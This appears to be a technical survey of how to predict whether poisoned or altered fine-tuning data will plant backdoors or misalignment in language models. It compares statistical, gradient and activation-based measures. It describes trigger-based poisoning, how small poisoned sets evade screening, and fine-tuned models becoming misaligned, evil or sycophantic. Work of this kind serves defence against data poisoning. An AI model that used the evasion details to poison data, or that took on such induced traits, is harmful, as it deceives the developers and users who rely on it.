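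The formula also helps reconcile this effect with the near-constant number. When there is plenty of matching clean data, the last term in the denominator is close to zero and L is roughly 1/(1 + c/k), which depends only on the count, so further clean data makes no difference. OATML's fine-tuning data always contained equal numbers of altered harmful requests with the trigger and harmful requests without it that were followed by refusals. These contrasting examples were present from the start, which may be why extra clean data neither helped nor hurt there.

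The regression is an incomplete account of the real models, and Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis. It can't explain why 50,000 altered lists are enough for Gemma-3-4b-it without any clean ones, and it doesn't include batches or an optimiser. In the regression, the peak for a fixed total falls at an altered fraction of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when the data match perfectly. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for lists that differ mainly in the user's name.

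### Measures that use only the altered examples

Whatever the mechanism, these experiments rule out any measure computed from the altered examples alone, whether by counting them, rating how suspicious they look or training a test model on them. Such a measure gives the 5,000 number lists the same score before and after the 100,000 clean lists are added, but the behaviour change with the trigger present is 0% in one case and 72.0% in the other.

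Adding the altered fraction to the score doesn't fix it. In another comparison, Clarke and colleagues combined 10,000 altered lists with 20,000 other examples. The model answered Michael in German 33.6% of the time when the other examples were clean number lists, but never when they were general instructions. Both datasets had the same altered examples and the same altered fraction, and differed only in the content of the clean data.

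Screening data in batches can miss a backdoor. A company might buy a fine-tuning set from a supplier, train a small model on it, find nothing wrong and approve it. If the company then mixes the set with similar data of its own, the test no longer applies, and training on the mixture may produce a backdoor that neither part would have produced alone. A measure meant to predict behaviour change therefore has to take the clean examples into account too, especially those that share the altered examples' task but lack their trigger.

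## Distances between data distributions

Statistical distances compare the whole altered dataset with the whole clean one, so they take the clean examples into account. They treat each dataset as a probability distribution, which gives every possible example a probability, and summarise the difference between the two distributions in one number. Statisticians developed most of them for other purposes, such as checking whether two samples come from the same source.

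### Five distances

In the formulas below, F and G are any two distributions, and F(z) is the probability of example z under F.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that F and G give to any one set of examples:

TV(F, G) = ½ Σ |F(z) − G(z)|

This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no examples in common. It ignores how similar two examples are, so replacing a sentence with a near-copy counts as much as replacing it with gibberish.

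The Kullback-Leibler divergence of F from G measures how much less probable the examples from F are under G, on average, than under F itself:

KL(F‖G) = Σ F(z) ln(F(z)/G(z))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two data distributions, F and G, is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It depends on the order of F and G, and it is infinite if any example possible under F is impossible under G. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds one bit (about 0.69 nats).

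The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, if moving probability costs its amount times the distance it travels:

W₁(F, G) = min E[d(z, w)]

Here E stands for an average, d is the distance between two examples, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing examples z from F with examples w from G. Weed and Bach (2017) point out in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that this distance between F and G is generally finite even where the Kullback-Leibler divergence is not.

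Maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference between the averages of any one function under F and under G, where the function must come from a chosen family of smooth functions. A kernel k, which scores the similarity of two examples, defines the family and gives a formula that a computer can evaluate directly:

MMD²(F, G) = E k(z, z′) + E k(w, w′) − 2E k(z, w)

The examples z and z′ are independent draws from F, and w and w′ are independent draws from G.

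A classifier two-sample test measures how well a classifier can tell examples from F and G apart. In the procedure from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), the analyst takes equally many examples from each dataset, labels them 0 or 1 by origin, shuffles them and sets some aside. The analyst then trains a classifier on the rest and records its accuracy on the examples set aside:

accuracy = correct guesses / n_test

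If F and G are the same, a classifier trained to tell their samples apart should have an accuracy near 50%. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½TV(F, G), so this test also estimates total variation. A weaker classifier gives an estimate that is too low.

### The distance shrinks with the altered fraction

Let M = (1 − ε)P + εQ be Huber's mixture of clean and altered examples. For any set of examples S,

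M(S) − P(S) = ε(Q(S) − P(S))

If M = (1 − ε)P + εQ, then M(A) − P(A) = ε(Q(A) − P(A)) for every event A. Total variation is the largest such difference in absolute value, so TV(M, P) = ε · TV(P, Q). The difference between the averages of any function also scales by ε, which gives MMD(M, P) = ε · MMD(P, Q). The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the largest difference between averages over functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, so W₁(M, P) = ε · W₁(P, Q).

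The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean distribution P and the altered distribution M depends on its direction. KL(P‖M) can't exceed −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the altered fraction, because M gives every clean example at least 1 − ε of its probability under P. This bound holds however strange the altered examples are, so KL(P‖M) adds almost no information beyond ε. KL(M‖P) is infinite if even one altered example is impossible under P, so it can't distinguish a harmless new sentence from a backdoor.

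In the toy regression, all the clean rows are identical, so P puts all its mass on a single point and the distances are easy to work out. The table uses Euclidean distance on (x₁, x₂, y) and the kernel exp(−d²/2) for maximum mean discrepancy.

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.0141 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.0112 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |
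| KL of altered from clean | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL of clean from altered | 0.01005 nats | 0.01005 nats | 0.01005 nats |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Change in prediction on (1, 1) | 0.502 | 0 | 0.0099 |

Edit A creates a backdoor and edit B has no effect, yet every distance in the table differs between them by at most a factor of 1.42. The largest difference, in the Wasserstein distance, has little to do with the model. A's distance is larger because A changes two numbers per row and B changes one.

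Something similar happens with real models. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examines attacks that make an image classifier misclassify one chosen image. With the altered fraction of the training data fixed at 1%, the success rate for the same image still varied a lot with the class the attacker wanted, although the total variation distance can't exceed 0.01 in any of these cases.

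Since these distances are proportional to ε, they have the same weaknesses. OATML's 250 documents worked about equally well at every model size, although the total variation was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. The number lists of Clarke and colleagues are a worse case. Clean examples can only reduce these distances, so adding the 100,000 clean lists divides the distance from the clean lists by 21, even though it makes the backdoor appear.

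### A distance for labelled datasets

The Wasserstein distance requires a distance between single examples, which is hard to define when the examples have labels. For example, no obvious number describes how far the label "shoe" in a set of clothing pictures is from the label "6" in a set of handwritten digits. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) proposed the optimal transport dataset distance to solve this problem.

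1. Represent each label by the examples that carry it. "Shoe" becomes the distribution of all the shoe pictures, and "6" the distribution of all the pictures of sixes.
2. Define the distance between two labels as the Wasserstein distance between their distributions.
3. Define the cost of turning one labelled example into another by combining the distance between their features with the distance between their labels. If x and x′ are the features and α and α′ the label distributions, the cost is (d(x, x′)² + W₂(α, α′)²)^½, where W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances.
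4. Find the cheapest way to turn the whole first dataset into the whole second one. The total cost is the distance between the datasets.

The second step is slow because computing all the label distances exactly can take time proportional to n⁵ log n for datasets of n examples with large classes. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore propose approximating each label's distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The distance between two Gaussians has a direct formula, and the result never exceeds the exact label distance.

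Microsoft's *Measuring dataset similarity using optimal transport* demonstrates why the labels matter. Shuffling the labels of two clouds of points raises the paper's new distance much more than a transport distance that uses only the features.

But the method doesn't always register a changed label. Suppose we treat the targets 0 and 1 in the toy regression as class labels and, for simplicity, add the feature distance to the label distance. Edit A, which is harmless, then has a distance of 0.02. Edit B, the backdoor, has the same distance, half of it from the ten changed rows and half from a slight shift in the feature distribution of label 0. Edit C changes the model but has a distance of exactly zero. It gives ten rows the new label 1, but their features are the same as those of the clean rows, so the two labels have the same feature distribution and the method treats them as the same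 label.

### How well it predicts transfer between datasets

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi wanted to predict how well transfer learning works, in which a developer trains a model on one dataset and then adapts it to another. They measured how much training on the first dataset reduced the error on the second. If the distance is a good predictor, the reduction should be larger when the two datasets are closer.

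Closer datasets did help more. The rank correlation was 0.59 both across five collections of small images (mostly handwritten digits and letters) and across sets of news articles, encyclopedia entries and product reviews. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distance ranked every case correctly. In two other tests, the images of the first dataset were cropped, rotated or recoloured to check whether versions closer to the second dataset transferred better. The correlation was 0.85 for two sets of digits and 0.74 for two sets of photographs, Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

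The distance is still slow to compute for large datasets. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, made it faster by reducing each example to a single number. They project the example's features onto a random direction to get one number. For its label, they project all the examples that carry that label and compute summary statistics of the results, starting with the mean. A randomly weighted sum of these numbers represents the example. Each dataset becomes a list of numbers, and sorting two such lists and pairing their entries in order gives the matching with the smallest total distance. Because one projection discards most of the information, they average the result over thousands of random projections. The computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples and doesn't depend on the number of classes.

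The faster, sliced version predicted transfer about as well as the original. For the small images, both had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the accuracy lost by adapting a model instead of training it fully on the second dataset. For text, both had a Pearson correlation of 0.48, and the sliced version took about a tenth of the time. For recoloured Tiny-ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-10, the sliced version reached 0.74 and the original 0.70. The figures for small images and text are lower than those from 2020, but the two papers define successful transfer differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

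These results are weak evidence about small deliberate edits. MNIST and a set of clothing pictures differ in every example, so ε is effectively 1, whereas a poisoned dataset may differ from its clean counterpart in one example out of ten thousand. The experiments also measured accuracy on ordinary test data, which a good backdoor barely changes, and nobody had chosen the datasets to get a low score.

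Even for ordinary transfer, how well a predictor works depends heavily on the choice of datasets. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found little consensus on which predictor is most reliable, because studies with different set-ups reach conflicting conclusions. In *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025), one leading score for ranking pretrained image models had an average correlation with the true ranking of 0.562 when the models had trained on ImageNet, and 0.143 when they had trained on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection. That score rates models and isn't a distance between datasets, but the difference is a reason not to trust a correlation from a single benchmark.

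### Comparing text

Nearly every document on the web is unique, so two clean crawls from different weeks might have few documents in common. Compared as lists of documents, they would have a total variation distance close to 1. Before comparing text, an analyst therefore has to choose a representation in which different documents can count as similar.

The simplest method is to compare how often n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens, occur in each dataset. Single tokens reflect vocabulary, and pairs and triplets also reflect some grammar. Analysts often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference between the two sets of frequencies.

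Another choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a passage so that passages with similar content get similar lists. Any distance that works on points in space then works on text. MAUVE, a measure designed to compare machine-written text with human writing, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how often passages from each dataset fall into each cluster. It measures the divergence of each dataset from a range of mixtures of the two, which keeps the divergences finite, and combines the results into a score from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

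The representation determines which edits the distance can detect. In the toy regression, if we compare only the inputs, the total variation is 0.01 for edits A and B and zero for C. If we compare only the targets, it is 0.01 for A and C and zero for B. We have to compare full rows to see that A changes both the inputs and the targets, and even then the distance doesn't show that the combination is what matters.

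N-gram distances between texts, like edit distance, react strongly to harmless rewording. An embedding based on meaning would be less sensitive to rewording, but it might also miss a rare trigger word, because one odd token hardly changes what a long document is about.

*TraceGuard* (2026) shows this dependence for image-caption pairs. For four attacks, a standard score for how well a caption fits its image had nearly the same distribution in poisoned and clean pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean pairs, the score caught at most 13% of the poisoned ones. For two attacks, another feature, based on how crowded the captions were in embedding space, had a large Wasserstein distance between poisoned and clean pairs. But this didn't make the poisoned captions easy to find, because they lay on the side that the detector classified as normal. Poisons did move further from the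 clean data as the attacks grew stronger, which is some evidence that distance and effect can go together once the representation and the type of attack are fixed.

### Do divergences predict the results of fine-tuning?

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested several divergences. They wanted to know when it helps to include specialised data in pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning. They measured the benefit as the percentage reduction in the fine-tuned model's loss on that kind of data, and expected the benefit to be larger for data unlike ordinary web text.

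In a controlled experiment, Baek and colleagues used English sentences with Japanese translations as the specialised data. They varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from zero to 10%, which changed the distance between the pretraining data and the translations. They measured this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence for single tokens, pairs and triplets, with MAUVE, and with a classifier two-sample test on sentence embeddings. Each measure's correlation with the benefit was stronger than 0.85 and in the expected direction.

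They then compared three natural collections with the web text used for pretraining. The benefit was 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The correlations for the n-gram divergences fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. MAUVE's correlation was −0.23, which is the right sign for a similarity score but weak. The classifier test's correlation went from +0.90 in the translation experiment to −0.98, so it ranked the collections almost exactly backwards. It rated music notation as the closest to web text, possibly because the embeddings reflected superficial features such as ordinary keyboard characters.

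With only three collections, a correlation of −0.98 could easily be chance. The classifier could also separate all three almost perfectly from web text, which left little room to rank them. Still, this result is what one would expect if a divergence works when datasets differ in one way and fails when they differ in several at once. The only measure that ranked all three correctly was the loss on the specialised data after fine-tuning a model pretrained without that data, and computing this loss requires training the model.

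In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, more than 1,300 times with different data and settings, and trained a predictor of the resulting score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The predictor uses 24 descriptors, chosen from over fifty candidates. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the token frequencies of the fine-tuning data and those of a pretraining corpus. On 370 runs that the predictor hadn't trained on, 95.1% of its predictions were within three percentage points of the true score.

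A token-level divergence therefore seems to give some useful information about ordinary performance. But ten of the 24 descriptors came from a 100-step trial training run on the actual model, which Luo and colleagues included because descriptions of the data alone can't show how training on it will affect a particular model. The predictor was also trained on hundreds of completed runs to predict a test score, and the experiment doesn't show that it would detect a backdoor.

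A smaller distance between datasets can even go with a larger change in a model's safety. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, using safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later fine-tuning dataset. They judged similarity by a language model's internal activations. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, the model trained on 5,000 similar safety examples had a harmfulness score of 44.67%, compared with 39.67% for the model trained on 5,000 dissimilar ones. The gap grew to about ten points when they mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data as a defence.

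The pattern did not hold when the later data consisted of 100 openly harmful examples and there was no defence. In that case, the model with similar safety data did slightly better, at 67.00% against 69.67%. This experiment measured the distance between two stages of training, not between a dataset and its clean version. It is still a problem for any rule that more distance means more change in behaviour, because data that closely resembles what a model learned earlier may be especially good at overwriting it.

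### Sampling noise

An analyst who has both the altered dataset and its clean version can compute some distances exactly, as in the toy regression. Often, though, the analyst has only a separate clean sample, or must use random samples because the full calculation is too slow. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, and this difference can hide a small edit.

The classifier test makes this easy to quantify. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), if the two distributions are the same, the accuracy is approximately normally distributed around 1/2 with variance 1/(4n_test), where n_test is the number of test examples. Its standard deviation is therefore 1/(2√n_test). An edit of size ε raises the best possible accuracy by at most ε/2. The edit is as large as one standard deviation of the noise when

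n_test = 1/ε²

For ε = 1%, this is 10,000 test examples, and detecting the edit reliably takes about six times as many. For ε = 0.00016%, the share of altered tokens in OATML's largest dataset, this is about 390 billion examples, which is more than the dataset has tokens.

A better statistic can reduce the number of examples needed. Accuracy records only whether each guess was right, not how confident the classifier was. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead, because they show how much more likely an example is under one distribution than under the other. If the altered examples contain something that never occurs in clean data, one such example is enough to reveal the edit, and a random sample of a few times 1/ε examples will probably contain one. But it is hard to know that something never occurs in clean data. A phrase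 absent from 10,000 clean documents could still have a true rate as high as about three in 10,000. Every document also contains some unusual phrases, so the analyst has to know which ones to worry about.

Estimates of the Wasserstein distance are much noisier when each example consists of many numbers. The typical error of an ordinary average, and therefore of maximum mean discrepancy, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) notes that this holds in any number of dimensions, even infinitely many. But for data spread continuously over d dimensions, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a lower limit proportional to n^(−1/d) for the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample and its own source.

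With ten dimensions and a constant of about one, reducing this noise to 0.01 would take 10²⁰ examples. The text embeddings that Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used have 768 dimensions. Real data usually varies in far fewer directions, and Weed and Bach show that the noise can fall much faster over some range of sample sizes, so the formula is too pessimistic for many datasets. The sliced distance has much less noise because it only compares lists of single numbers, but its random projections may dilute a difference that exists in only a few directions.

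A small sample can also miss rare edits. Baek and colleagues computed MAUVE from 5,000 passages per dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues often used 5,000 examples for the exact transport distance. If one example in 10,000 is altered, most random samples of 5,000 contain no altered examples, so no distance computed from them can reveal the edit.

A sensible precaution is to split the clean reference data into two random parts and measure the distance between them. If, for samples of the same size, the altered dataset is no further from the reference than the two clean parts are from each other, the result doesn't show whether the dataset is clean. We don't know how much clean data an analyst needs in general. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a practical test that starts from some clean data, but lists the minimum amount as an open question.

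### The case for divergences

Despite these problems, divergences are useful because an analyst can compute them without training the target model or naming the behaviour they are worried about. An n-gram divergence also doesn't depend on which model the developer later chooses. This means it can't account for differences between models, but it also makes the calculation easy for somebody else to repeat with little compute.

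Total variation and the Wasserstein distance are metrics, and so is maximum mean discrepancy with a suitable kernel. They are zero only for identical distributions, they don't depend on the order of the two datasets, and they satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi prove that their dataset distance is also a metric if each label is represented by the distribution of its examples.

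When the clean counterpart is missing, the triangle inequality can still bound its distance from the altered dataset. Suppose an older, trusted crawl is at distance 0.30 from the clean counterpart, by some separate estimate, and at distance 0.31 from the altered dataset. The distance between the altered dataset and its clean counterpart must then be between 0.01 and 0.61. This range is too wide to reveal a small edit, but a closer reference dataset would give a much narrower one.

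Divergences also limit how much altering a dataset can change a model's average loss. If the loss on every example is between 0 and 1, the average loss on the altered dataset differs from that on the clean one by at most the total variation. This holds for any model and any alteration, including one chosen by an attacker. The Wasserstein distance gives a similar limit if the loss can't change faster than a known rate as the example changes. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also mention discrepancy distances, which only consider the predictors that a given learning method could produce. These have led to guarantees about how well a model trained on one dataset will do on another, but they are often too hard to compute for the large datasets used in practice.

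The total variation bound compares one fixed model on two datasets, but measuring behaviour change requires comparing two models trained on different datasets. In the toy regression, the model trained on edit A has an average squared error of 0.000025 on the clean rows and about 0.0025 on the altered ones, well within the limit of 0.01. However, it predicts 0.502 on (1, 1), where the clean model predicts 0. The clean dataset has no rows with that input, so the model's prediction there doesn't affect an average over the clean data.

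## Distances in a model's gradients and activations

A divergence has the same value whichever model a developer later trains, so it can't show which differences in the data will affect that model. An analyst can instead run both datasets through a model and compare the gradients or activations, without training on the altered data. Gradients show how each example would change the model's parameters. Activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, show how the model represents each example.

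### The change in the mean gradient

The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) has one entry for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on example z would rise if that parameter increased slightly from its present value, and θ stands for all the present values together. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way, so that the loss falls. Averaging over the N examples of a dataset D gives the mean gradient,

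g_D(θ) = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

and the alteration changes it by

Δ(θ) = g_altered(θ) − g_clean(θ)

The length of this vector, ‖Δ‖, is a distance between the two datasets for one particular model. If the altered dataset follows Huber's mixture, Δ equals ε times the difference between the mean gradients of the altered and clean examples. The distance therefore shrinks with the altered fraction, as most of the divergences do, but it also depends on how strongly the altered examples would change the model.

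In the toy regression, the loss on a row is ½(y − prediction)², so the row's gradient is −(y − prediction)x. When both weights are zero, every prediction is zero, and every clean row has a gradient of zero because its target is also zero. Each changed row in edit A has the gradient (−1, −1), and ten of these among 1,000 rows change the mean gradient by (−0.01, −0.01).

| Edit | Change in mean gradient, Δ | Length of Δ | Change in prediction on (1, 1) |
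| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.0141 | 0.502 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Edit B gets a value of zero because its targets agree with the model's predictions. None of the distances between full rows gave it a value of zero. Training on the clean data produces zero weights. If the altered data has no gradient at those weights, they are still the best ones, so training on the altered data produces them too. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because training can reach many different solutions.

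The measure does much worse on edits A and C. Their lengths differ by a factor of 1.4, but their effects on (1, 1) differ by a factor of about 50. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the starting point, not how far the weights can move before the slope levels off. The unchanged rows stop the first weight almost immediately in edit C but don't constrain the second weight in edit A, so the second weight moves about fifty times as far. Influence functions correct for this by accounting for the curvature of the loss.

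### Direction and spread

Two alterations can change the mean gradient by the same amount in unrelated directions. The cosine compares directions and ignores length:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the changes caused by edits A and C it is 0.71, because both edits affect the first weight but only A affects the second. The cosine between the mean gradients of the clean and altered datasets is undefined here because the clean gradient is zero. Large models have a milder form of this problem. Once a model has learned the clean data well, the clean gradient is small and noise largely determines its direction.

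It is often more useful to compare Δ with the gradient of a behaviour. Let b(θ) be some number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. If the model takes one small training step of size η on the altered data instead of the clean data, b changes by approximately

−η ∇b(θ) · Δ(θ)

Unlike a length, this gradient projection has a sign, so it can show that an alteration would make the behaviour rarer. In the toy regression, the behaviour is the prediction on (1, 1), whose gradient is (1, 1). The predicted change is 0.02η for edit A, zero for B and 0.01η for C. The ratio between A and C has risen from 1.4 to 2, still far below 50.

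Averaging can also hide changes to the data. If half the altered examples push the parameters one way and the other half push them back, Δ is zero. This cancellation may hold at only one point in training, or fail when the two halves land in different batches. An analyst can avoid this by computing a separate gradient for every example and treating each dataset as a cloud of points. Any distance between distributions then applies, including the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy. Maximum mean discrepancy equals ‖Δ‖ when its kernel is the dot product; with other kernels, it also depends on the clouds' spread and shape. In the toy regression, the Wasserstein distance between the clouds equals ‖Δ‖ for all three edits, because the ten changed rows all have the same gradient. On real text, it would probably be larger than ‖Δ‖, and some of the difference could come from harmless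 rewording that changes individual gradients in ways that cancel out on average.

### Random projection and the choice of checkpoint

For a model with seven billion parameters, one gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A computer can still calculate the mean gradient by storing only a running total, but storing thousands of separate gradients is impractical.

The usual remedy is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same matrix with k rows and random entries of mean zero and variance 1/k. This reduces each gradient to k numbers while roughly preserving lengths and dot products. The typical error in a small cosine is about 1/√k, or 0.011 for k = 8,192. An error of this size matters because directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and even related gradients can have a cosine of only 0.02.

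All these values also depend on the checkpoint, the saved copy of the parameters at which the analyst computes the gradients. For fine-tuning, the obvious choice is the model before fine-tuning, since training on either dataset would start there. In pretraining, the parameters start as random numbers, and gradients computed there are probably a poor guide to what the model will learn by the end of training, so the analyst needs a partly trained model, preferably one that hasn't trained on the altered data.

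Using the wrong checkpoint can make even the result for edit B misleading. Suppose the second weight of the toy regression starts at 0.5 instead of 0. This model makes the same predictions as the clean model on the clean data, because the second feature is always zero there. But Δ is now (−0.005, −0.005) for edit A, (0.005, 0.005) for B and (−0.01, 0) for C. Δ is as long for the harmless edit B as for the backdoor A, and it is longest for C. Edit B gets a non-zero value because it would correct a model that already reacts to the trigger.

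Values from different checkpoints are therefore not comparable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) scores fine-tuning examples before and after rewriting their responses, and it computes both scores at the same checkpoint so that only the example's gradient changes.

### A forecast from the first training step

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether gradients taken before fine-tuning predict its results. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. The two main datasets contained the same insecure code, but one presented it as material for a security course. Earlier work had found that this educational framing largely prevents emergent misalignment.

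Nadaf needed a measure of behaviour that has a gradient, which the percentage of bad answers doesn't. For each of 195 test prompts on unrelated subjects, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and defined the margin as the log-probability of the first minus that of the second. The forecast for a prompt is

R = ∇m · u, with u = −sign(∇L)

where m is the prompt's margin and L is the average loss on 64 fine-tuning examples. The vector u is the first step taken by Adam, a common optimiser, which initially moves every parameter by the same amount. Using only the signs stops a dataset from getting a high value merely because its text is surprising to the model. It also discards most of the information about size, so R compares directions and says little about how much altered data there is.

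Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margins at six points during training, up to step 375. Across 75 groups of related prompts, the correlation between the forecast and the actual change was between 0.77 and 0.80, and it was as high after 20 steps as after 375.

Most of this correlation, however, reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves, whatever the training data. The forecasts from the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and the forecast from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well. A measure of an alteration has to show which dataset caused the changes, but Nadaf concludes that this correlation shows only which prompts move.

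The evidence on the second is much weaker. The forecast was higher for the ordinary insecure code than for the educational version in 69% of the groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of what the two had in common. The margins rose slightly more after training on the ordinary version, by an average of 39.5 nats against 35.0. But another model that judged freely written answers found more misalignment after training on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%) than on the ordinary one (1.8% to 5.2%).

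Comparing datasets with different content works worse still:

| Direction in parameter space | Mean cosine with the margin's gradient |
| --- | --- |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code with the educational framing | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with the answers shuffled | 0.0317 |
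| Actual weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

This measure rates harmless chat as more dangerous than insecure code. The weight changes that actually made three models misaligned have the lowest cosines apart from the random direction, so the start of training seems to predict its overall direction poorly. Those three models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison is loose.

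The gradient measure appears to carry some information when two datasets are nearly identical and differ in one respect, as an altered dataset and its clean version do. But the effect was small here even though the framing of every example differed, and it would presumably be much smaller if only one example in a hundred changed. Random projection could easily hide an effect that small, since an error of 0.011 is already about seven times the difference between the first two rows. For this reason, Nadaf used the full gradients and summed them in high precision.

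### Persona vectors

Activations are much smaller than gradients. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents each token at each layer with 5,120 numbers, while a gradient has billions. Recording activations also doesn't require computing gradients. Activations are easier to interpret too, because some directions in activation space correspond to recognisable traits.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of a paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes an automated way to find such a direction for any trait that somebody can put into words. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the steps:

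1. A researcher names and describes the trait. Sycophancy, for example, might be excessive agreeableness and flattery.
2. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it.
3. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction.
4. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer.
5. The persona vector is the mean of these averages for answers that show the trait, minus the mean for answers that don't.

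The researcher tries vectors from several layers and keeps the one that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations. This addition, called steering, also tests whether the vector is related to the trait. In Anthropic's experiments, adding the "evil" vector made the models write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user.

Nadaf tested causation in a similar way, but with a group of up to four directions per layer instead of one. Adding the leading direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing the group from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the same group from the gradients had no effect. The activations may therefore be a better place than the parameters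 to look for this behaviour. But removing the group from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

### The projection difference

A persona vector v can score a training set before anybody trains on it. For each prompt xᵢ, the analyst records the average activation a(xᵢ, yᵢ) over the training response yᵢ. The model then writes its own response yᵢ′ to the same prompt, and the analyst records a(xᵢ, yᵢ′). The average projection difference is

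(1/N) Σ v · [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)]

A large positive value means the training responses show more of the trait than the model's own responses do. Without the subtraction, an ordinary answer to a question about crime might score highly on "evil" because of its subject. The model's own answer to that question would score about as highly, so the two scores roughly cancel out.

The projection difference uses the model's own responses as its baseline, so it can be computed without a clean dataset. It therefore measures distance from the model's present behaviour, and even a clean dataset will have a large projection difference if it teaches a new style. If a clean counterpart with the same prompts is available, the analyst can subtract its projection difference from that of the altered dataset. This cancels the model's own responses and leaves only the difference between the altered and clean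 responses along v.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derived the projection difference as a simplified gradient measure. They start with the dot product of the gradient of the activation along v on a test prompt and the gradient of the loss on a training example. This can be written as v · M h, where h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and the matrix M describes how much a parameter change made for the training input also affects the test input. They drop M to get v · h, then informally approximate h by the difference between the two activations.

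The toy regression shows why leaving out M matters. The prediction corresponds to the activation, and M is the dot product of the test and training inputs. For the test input (1, 1), M is 2 for the changed rows of edit A, which contain the trigger, and 1 for those of edit C, which don't. The projection difference corresponds to the average of target minus prediction. This average is still zero for the harmless edit B, but it is 0.01 for both the backdoor (edit A) and the edit with a tiny effect (edit C), so it can't distinguish between them.

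Leaving out M saves a lot of time. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the curvature calculation, and 142 seconds with the projection difference. Generating the model's own responses took most of the 142 seconds. A cruder version that skips this step took 57 seconds.

### Does it predict the result of fine-tuning?

Chen, Arditi and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that induced evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) in two open-weight models with seven and eight billion parameters. One dataset contained only wrong answers to math problems, yet it induced all three traits. According to Anthropic, the activations were a good predictor of which traits each dataset would induce.

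They also applied the method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Fine-tuning on the examples with the highest projection differences produced more of the trait than fine-tuning on random examples, and those with the lowest usually produced less. This held even after a language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait. Some of the flagged examples looked harmless, so counting visibly bad examples would have missed them. For instance, requests for romantic role-play scored highly on sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

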